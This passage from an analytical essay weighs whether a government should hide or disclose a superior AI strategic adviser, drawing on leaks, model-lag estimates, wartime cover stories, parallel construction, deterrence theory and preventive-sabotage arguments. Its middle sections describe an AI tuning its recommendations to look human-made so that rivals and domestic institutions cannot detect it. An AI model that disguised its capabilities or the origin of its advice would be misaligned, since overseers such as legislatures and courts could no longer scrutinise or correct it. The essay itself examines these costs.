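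Leaks can reveal something about how a system works. In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 500,000 lines of code, for its programming tool Claude Code. The security researcher Aaron Turner, cited in a Chinese article that ChinaTalk translated, thought the leak had shortened the time adversaries would need to replicate America's advantage. The files contained the software around the model, not the model itself. For an AI adviser, the equivalent would be the software that controls which intelligence reports the model sees and how it compares possible plans.

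A published clue can save a rival years of observation. In the earlier example, an adviser raises a government's success rate from 50% to 65%, and a rival that starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the adviser exists must observe about 166 decisions to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the rival first reads a credible press report that is twenty times as likely to appear if the government has such an adviser as if it does not, its odds rise to 1 to 5 and it needs about 101 decisions. At ten comparable decisions a year, the report saves the rival six and a half years.

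Most real reports would be weaker evidence than this. A ministry that signs a contract for AI planning software may never use it, or may use it only for routine work such as formatting briefings. Vendors have reasons to exaggerate. If every large government buys such software, a report that one of them has done so is little evidence that its adviser is exceptional.

Published sources still weaken the case for rationing good decisions. If a rival already believes that a state has a superior adviser because of what companies and officials have said, the state gains little by passing up opportunities. If the state's advantage comes from a system no outsider has heard of, its decisions matter more as evidence, but so do its contractors, procurement records and employees who could talk.

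### How much a short lead leaves to protect

Concealing a capability can preserve a lead only for as long as the lead would have lasted anyway. The best available measure of how long leads last is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of four months, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks.

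The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated both models' scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's.

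Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, shows the difference. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), which scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, Kimi was therefore five months behind at release and more than six months behind by the end of May.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that by October the best open model trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests run models without the specialised tools that developers train them to use.

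Even so, a lead of this length leaves little for secrecy to save, because a rival also needs time to respond. If the lead would last T months in secret, exposure comes after t months and the rival then needs k months to build its own adviser, the holder loses

max(0, T − t − k)

months of its lead. Suppose that exposure comes after one month and the rival needs six more. With the earlier value of 10 units a month for the advantage, the losses are as follows.

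| Length of the lead if secret | Months lost through exposure | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 0 |
| 8 months | 1 | 10 |
| 12 months | 5 | 50 |
| 24 months | 17 | 170 |

With a four-month lead, the rival catches up through its existing work before any programme it started in response could produce results. The case for using the adviser freely is therefore stronger than under the threshold rule for an expiring lead, because that rule assumes exposure would end the advantage at once.

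The formula covers only copying. Within days, a rival could also become more guarded, plant false information or attempt sabotage. Through a rival's caution and false information, the holder can lose at most the value of its remaining lead, which is 30 units with three months to go, but an attack by a frightened rival could do far more harm.

A short lead also gives the rival little time to detect anything. In four months, the rival in the example above would see about three comparable decisions, which would typically raise its odds from 1:100 to about 1:87. A government that deliberately lost disputes during those months would be giving them up to prevent a discovery that was very unlikely to happen in time.

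The four-month figure comes from models that rivals could test, study and often distil, which weakens this argument. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of some Chinese laboratories depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, followers would take longer to match a model they could not access.

Mythos is a rough comparison, since rivals knew of it from the day it was announced but had no ordinary way to use it. The Z.ai co-founder's forecast implies a lag of almost nine months at most, and ChinaTalk reports that the American think tank IAPS expects a Chinese equivalent in February 2027, ten months after the announcement. AI Under Heaven gives four to six months as the usual delay for Chinese versions of new American models. Both figures for Mythos are forecasts, and the longer wait may reflect an unusually large jump in ability. Still,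 the comparison suggests that a state could keep much of its lead by denying rivals access to its adviser, even if they knew it existed.

A government's lead could also be longer than the lead measured from public data. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, and its index can rank only models with enough public test results. An adviser built on an unreleased model would therefore have an additional lead of unknown length. It might also have classified reports and years of feedback from officials, which a rival could not get by downloading a better model. Nobody has measured how quickly skill at strategy spreads, and the index does not test how well a model can advise a government.

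## Disguising an AI adviser, or disclosing it

A state whose lead in AI will last only a few months gains little by hiding its adviser. A state that expects a longer lead, or fears a rival's reaction, can try to hide where its good decisions come from. To do so, it must either give up some of the adviser's value or rely on an explanation for those decisions that the rival could check.

### Carrots and Cat's Eyes

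In late September 1940, the Royal Air Force introduced a night fighter with a new radar set that could follow a bomber in the dark. John Cunningham had the first success with it that November and had won twelve combats by the following May. Britain was keeping radar out of the news, so the Air Ministry told the public that he had exceptional night vision and nicknamed him "Cat's Eyes", as he recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *Cat’s Eyes*. Lord Woolton, the food minister, promised people they could see as well as Cunningham if they ate enough carrots.

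Nobody has shown that this fooled the Germans. John Stolarczyk, who runs an online carrot museum and has studied the wartime files, says in Smithsonian magazine's *Carrots Can’t Help You See in the Dark* that he has no evidence they fell for it. Bryan Legate of the Royal Air Force Museum doubts that the British meant to fool them. German intelligence knew about Britain's ground radar, and Germany had radar in its own aircraft. The story was still useful at home, because carrots did not have to be shipped in and, as Live Science reports, British production of them rose by 300% during the war.

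German aircrews doubted that carrots explained why raids on Britain were becoming more dangerous, but they still wondered what did. An analyst might have tested the story by comparing bomber losses on moonlit and dark nights, because sharp eyesight helps most in moonlight, while radar also works when a pilot can see almost nothing. A rival could test a cover story for an AI adviser in the same way. If a government hints that it has a spy in the rival's foreign ministry, the rival could check whether the government does best on matters that the ministry knows about.

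Crediting a named official may be more convincing, since ministers usually claim the credit for good decisions anyway. Cunningham suited the purpose because he really was an excellent pilot. But officials retire, and if a run of good agreements credited to one foreign minister continues under three successors, a rival will start to look for something all four had in common. The rival may also try to recruit the minister, who knows the real source of the advice. And colleagues who believe she is exceptionally gifted may defer to her when she ignores the AI.

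### A second route to the same answer

A cover story is most robust when it is partly true. American police and prosecutors use this kind of story in parallel construction, which Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* defines as deliberately concealing the true origin of evidence by creating another explanation of how the authorities found it. Suppose secret surveillance suggests that someone in Dallas has broken immigration law. The government asks a local officer to follow her car until she commits a traffic violation, and later pretends that the traffic stop began the investigation. Human Rights Watch studied records from 95 criminal cases and concluded that officials use the method frequently, possibly every day.

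Police also disguise their use of AI. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in which police in 15 US states had used facial recognition software. According to an extract in the AI Incident Database, officers often wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or said that a witness or another officer had made the identification.

A government with an AI adviser could give the same problem to a human team without telling them the AI's answer. If the team proposed the same plan, the leaders could adopt it and use the team's genuine memoranda to explain where it came from. The Allies similarly used reconnaissance flights to provide a plausible source for intelligence they had obtained from decrypts.

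But the team will often fail to find the plan, especially when the AI's plan is one that people would rarely think of. Leaders can drop hints, but then the team knows that the leaders wanted a particular answer. A series of lucky discoveries also becomes suspicious. If an ordinary traffic stop turned up drugs one time in fifty and a stop based on a secret tip did so half the time, each find would be 25 times as likely with a tip as without one. Two finds in a row would multiply the odds of a tip by 625.

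Parallel construction also requires many people to know about it. Reuters revealed in 2013 that the Drug Enforcement Administration used it, after obtaining documents showing that the agency trained its agents to "recreate" the investigative trail. A government that routinely disguised its AI's advice would need similar instructions, and somebody could leak them.

### What rationing gives up

The holder could instead act only on advice that already has an ordinary explanation. Suppose an AI adviser offers the ten opportunities below. The value of each is how much better the result would be than if the leaders had acted without the AI.

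| Opportunity | Value | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a clause in a fishing treaty | 1 | Government lawyers noticed the problem |
| Sending a trade mission a month early | 1 | Exporters asked for it |
| Postponing a tariff | 2 | Published trade figures |
| Buying grain before a poor harvest | 3 | Satellite images of crops |
| Backing an unlikely candidate to run an international agency | 3 | None |
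| Moving a patrol ship to a quiet strait | 4 | An annual exercise |
| Lending money to a small neighbour | 6 | The neighbour asked for a loan |
| Dropping an old demand in border talks | 8 | None |
| Approaching a rival's closest ally | 12 | None |
| Combining gas, debt and fishing rights in a deal nobody had proposed | 20 | None |

The ten opportunities are worth 60 in total, and the six with an ordinary explanation are worth 17, so a holder who takes only those six loses 72% of the gain. If explanations had nothing to do with value, taking six of the ten would lose only 40% on average. The loss is larger here because we assume that the most valuable ideas are the ones human advisers would have been least likely to have. This is a natural assumption for an adviser whose advantage lies in better ideas. The holder of an adviser that mainly prevented careless mistakes would lose much less,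 since avoiding a mistake rarely needs explaining.

A rule this strict is probably a bad one. Suppose the holder would lose 60 units if exposed, as in the earlier case of a rival that caught up after 18 months instead of 24. The large deal is then worth making unless it raises the probability of exposure by more than about 33 percentage points. The limit is 20 points for approaching the rival's ally and 5 for the unlikely candidate. If the holder makes the large deal as well as the six explained moves, it gains 37 units, 38% less than the maximum, before counting the risk of exposure.

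The holder could also create an explanation. It might pay for a conference where academics discuss combined deals on gas, debt and fishing, then adopt the idea six months later. If the expense and delay amount to a loss of 5 units, the total is 32.

### Plans that a human staff could have written

An AI could also disguise its own advice by recommending the best plan that a good human staff might have produced. If such plans captured 40% of the value of the four unexplained opportunities, the holder would get about 34 of the 60 units without making any move that looked beyond human ability.

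Chess programmers have built engines that play like people. Maia, released in 2020, learned from millions of online games to predict the move that a player of a given rating would make, and its predictions are right about half the time. Later engines are a few percentage points more accurate. One of them, Allie, also imitates how long people think and when they resign. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength was on average within 49 rating points of its opponents'. Timing was one of the clues that exposed people who were pretending not to know an answer, so imitating human timing would also help a government hide its AI adviser.

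Imitation alone produces only human-level play. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, went further by weighing the expected value of a move against a penalty for departing from human play. If a good human staff would choose option a with probability h(a), and the option is worth v(a), the planner chooses it with probability

π(a) ∝ h(a) e^(v(a)/λ),

where a larger λ means a heavier penalty. The penalty itself is λ times

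Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/h(a)].

If a rival knows both sets of probabilities, this sum is also the average amount by which each decision raises the rival's log odds that an AI is involved. No other way of choosing gains more while giving the rival the same amount of evidence.

Suppose a human staff would choose a conventional option worth 0 in 60% of cases, a clever one worth 2 in 39% and a very strange one worth 5 in 1%. The staff's choices would average 0.83, and always choosing the strange option would add 4.17. The table shows how much of that gain remains with different penalties, and how many such decisions a rival would need to see to go from even odds to 20 to 1.

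| Penalty λ | Chance of the strange option | Share of the gain kept | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 44% | 3 |
| 2 | 7% | 17% | 16 |
| 5 | 2% | 6% | 119 |

Looking convincingly human over a long period therefore means giving up nearly all the gain in this example. Real rivals know less, since they see only some decisions and can only guess what a human staff would have done. But the AI would have to guess too, and it would have nothing like Maia's millions of games to learn from. If it guessed badly, it might make too many mistakes, as the people pretending in Hangman did.

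A simpler method is to have the staff write several plans before anyone consults the AI, then let the AI choose among them. Every plan then has a human author and a dated draft, so the state has little to disguise except that it chooses unusually well. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of five is 1.16 better. The state gains less than this, because leaders already choose better than at random and the AI will sometimes choose wrongly. The state also loses any ideas that the staff didn't have.

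### Admitting to a weaker AI

Many governments already say that their officials use AI, so a state with a superior AI adviser could disclose the adviser but understate how good it is. Contracts, staff gossip and fast replies would then reveal nothing new.

This can make the secret much harder to uncover. The rival in the earlier example needed about 66 decisions to recognise an adviser that raised the success rate from 50% to 65%. If the rival instead believes the holder has an ordinary AI that succeeds 60% of the time, it needs about 566 decisions to become equally sure.

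The United States may have done something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes how French intelligence obtained a dossier on what Soviet spies wanted to learn about Western technology. The Americans allegedly used it to feed the Soviets false details. The Soviets learned that stealth worked, but in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. The alleged deception concerned how stealth worked, whereas a state that understates its AI misleads its rival about how capable the AI is.

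However, if a rival had never considered AI, a state that admits to using an AI adviser shows it where to look and gives the rival's spies a system to ask about. The admission is therefore most useful to a state whose rivals already assume that it takes advice from AI.

### Costs at home and among allies

These methods deceive a state's own institutions as well as its rivals. Human Rights Watch objects to parallel construction because when the police hide how they found evidence, judges cannot decide whether the method was lawful and defendants cannot challenge it. Fortune (2025) reports that police departments treat a facial recognition match as a lead, not proof, so prosecutors do not have to disclose it and many defendants never learn that an AI identified them.

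A legislature that received a staff memorandum in place of an AI's reasoning would have the same problem. Its members could question a minister about arguments that had not decided the matter, and if the AI had made an error, they would be looking for it in the wrong document. A court reviewing sanctions against a company would likewise be judging reasons that the government wrote after the decision. Some legislatures already give a small committee secret access to intelligence. A similar committee could reduce the problem here, but its members would need the AI's records and experts who could interpret them.

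Allies may refuse to act on unexplained advice. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several European governments, and Ukraine's own, doubted it would happen even though the United States and Britain had published detailed warnings, according to Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*. An ally asked to move its troops on the unexplained advice of a secret AI would have much less evidence to judge. Offering a false explanation is riskier. In 2003, the American case for invading Iraq rested on intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist, and Nilsson writes that this damaged the credibility of American intelligence agencies for decades.

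Disguise also makes it harder for leaders to learn whether the advice is good. If they too need 66 decisions that follow the AI to see the improvement, but follow it in only six cases out of ten, they must wait for 110 decisions. They also follow it only when ordinary reasoning supports it, so these cases show little about whether its strange ideas work. Those ideas could do the most damage if the AI is mistaken.

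The more closely a government guards a capability, the fewer people can learn to use it. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players know nothing about secret weapons except that they are supposed to work. One American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Ministers who first consult a secret AI during a war would have no experience in judging when to overrule it. Officials who do not know about the AI might also wrongly attribute its successes to an improvement in their own judgement.

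### The case for disclosure

A secret capability cannot deter anyone. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but has not yet told the Americans when a rogue general orders an attack. Green and Long use the film to introduce the problem of whether to reveal a capability. A state that keeps a capability secret gets no political benefit from it, and a state that only claims to have one may not be believed, but demonstrating it helps rivals to counter it.

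They suggest asking two questions before revealing anything: whether the state has other ways of doing the same thing, and how easily the rival could respond. In the 1960s the United States kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, because the Soviets could respond by making them quieter. The Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the Americans took years to recover some of what they had lost. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other sources, and changing Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive.

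By these criteria, an AI adviser is a better candidate for disclosure than a codebreaking operation, because a rival cannot quickly shut it off and a state that expects a better model within a year does not depend on one irreplaceable system. The case for disclosure is weaker if the adviser depends on predicting the rival. In a published response, *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) also raised the risk of technological diffusion, which for an AI adviser could mean that rivals build their own sooner.

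*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a paper by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, presents a formal model of a crisis in which an aggressor and a defender are each unsure how strong the other is. In the model, there are three situations in which a state should reveal a secret capability.

In the first case, a state is much stronger than its rival realises. Revealing a new weapon can make the rival back down, which takes fewer resources than fighting or sending a fleet. In the second case, the two sides are about equally strong, but the rival's leaders are taking reckless risks, perhaps because they feel they are losing. Evidence that they have misjudged the balance of power may make them stop and negotiate. In the third case, a state has performed badly in another war and reveals a new weapon to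 show that it is stronger than it looks. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to do this because of its setbacks in Ukraine.

All three depend on the rival noticing the capability and revising its estimate. A missile test does this in minutes, but a government has no equivalent test for an AI adviser. It could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast, which fixes the text without revealing it, and release the text after the event. A rival could then confirm that the AI had been right in advance. To be convincing, the government would have to do this for every forecast, including the wrong ones, because anyone can produce an impressive record by revealing only the successes. Even then, a record of accurate forecasts would not show that the AI knows how to win a crisis.

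The CSIS model is also an argument about what rational states should do, and nobody has tested it against a large set of crises. Jensen and colleagues turned to a model partly because states conceal and exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record unreliable. They warn that officials tend to exaggerate threats, which can create pressure to reveal a weapon too early.

The most extensive recent experiment with disclosing intelligence took place before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From December 2021, the United States and Britain published Russian troop numbers, the expected timing of the attack, and Russia's plans to stage a pretext for it and replace the Ukrainian government. A week before the invasion, the head of British defence intelligence tweeted a map of its likely routes.

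Zegart, in *Spy vs. Spy*, suggests three reasons for this openness. The truth would reach the public before Russia's false version did. President Putin would have to spend time worrying about how his plans had leaked. And other countries would find it harder to stay neutral by pretending to believe Moscow.

The disclosures did not prevent the invasion, but Nilsson argues that they deprived Russia of surprise and of its staged pretexts, leaving Ukraine better prepared and the West more united. It is hard to say how much of this unity came from the disclosures, because the invasion itself would have united many governments. Deterrence is even harder to assess. Zegart points out that if Putin had called off the attack, many people would have concluded that he had never planned one and that the intelligence was wrong. A state that disclosed its AI's warnings would face the same problem whenever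 disclosure deterred an attack.

A state with an AI adviser may learn most from how the two governments supported their claims. They did not explain how they had learned of Russia's plans, but commercial satellite pictures showed the tanks, and amateur investigators could check many of the claims. A government could similarly publish its AI's conclusion together with public evidence for it, much as in parallel construction but without lying about where the idea came from. This suits findings of fact better than strategy, because an ally has no comparable way to check whether a proposed treaty is the best one available.

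Disclosure can also be partial. Holmes thinks a state can show what a weapon can do while withholding technical details. A government could likewise announce that AI had improved its planning and let allied officials question the system, while keeping the model and its data secret. Rivals might then waste resources. CSBA, another Washington research institute, recommends considering disclosures that would induce a competitor to spend money on defences. With AI this could backfire, because the rival might spend the money on a better adviser.

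Governments probably disclose less than they should. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* observes that the risks of revealing a capability are likely to weigh more heavily than hypothetical benefits, and that secrecy often results from classification rules and habit. Officials can expect blame if they reveal a secret that a rival then exploits, but probably not for a war that disclosure might have prevented.

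### The danger of preventive sabotage

The strongest argument against disclosure is that it could provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a great power tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, because they would be in danger if it succeeded and also if it lost control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists.

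They describe how a rival's response would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might blame bad luck. The rival would next turn to open cyberattacks on datacentres and their power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Building a datacentre deep underground would take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

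As an example of a provocation, Hendrycks and colleagues cite an American commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Satellites would easily spot the desert compound they imagine for it, and China would not wait for the project to succeed. The United States thought along similar lines in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

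An AI that advises ministers on trade talks and troop movements falls well short of such a project, but a rival might not see the difference. If a government announced that its AI was better at strategy than any human, the rival could reasonably wonder what else it could do, such as design weapons or improve itself. The rival would also learn from the announcement which leaders relied on the AI and how much they would lose without it.

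Hendrycks and colleagues note that secrecy is also dangerous, because even a rumour that a state is fortifying its datacentres could frighten its rivals. They recommend more transparency, so that rivals can tell a threatening project from ordinary commercial AI without relying on spies. Inspectors could visit datacentres, and an AI might eventually check the code on site and report only whether the facility was breaking an agreement. This disclosure is meant to show that a system has no threatening purpose, unlike the disclosure recommended under the CSIS model, which shows how powerful a weapon is.

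MAIM requires rivals to observe each other's AI progress, and Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that doing so reliably is harder than the proposal assumes. Pruet and colleagues' point about advances inside small datacentres supports him. If rivals cannot see such advances, a hidden adviser is fairly safe from sabotage, and announcing it gives up that protection. Leaders who shared Weisiger's doubts about military AI would also have little reason to attack.

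A state deciding whether to disclose its AI adviser should compare the risk of attack under secrecy and disclosure, because a rival may discover a hidden adviser. Suppose that an attack would do 1,000 units of damage, that disclosure would bring 30 units of benefit through deterrence and allied trust, and that a rival told about the adviser would attack with a probability of 5%. A rival that discovered a hidden adviser would be more alarmed and would attack with a probability of 10%. If the chance of discovery is 30%, secrecy carries a 3% risk of attack. Disclosure raises that risk by two percentage points, adding 20 units of expected loss, which is less than the 30-unit benefit, so the state should disclose. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, disclosure raises the risk by four points, adding 40 units of expected loss, and the state should keep the adviser secret.
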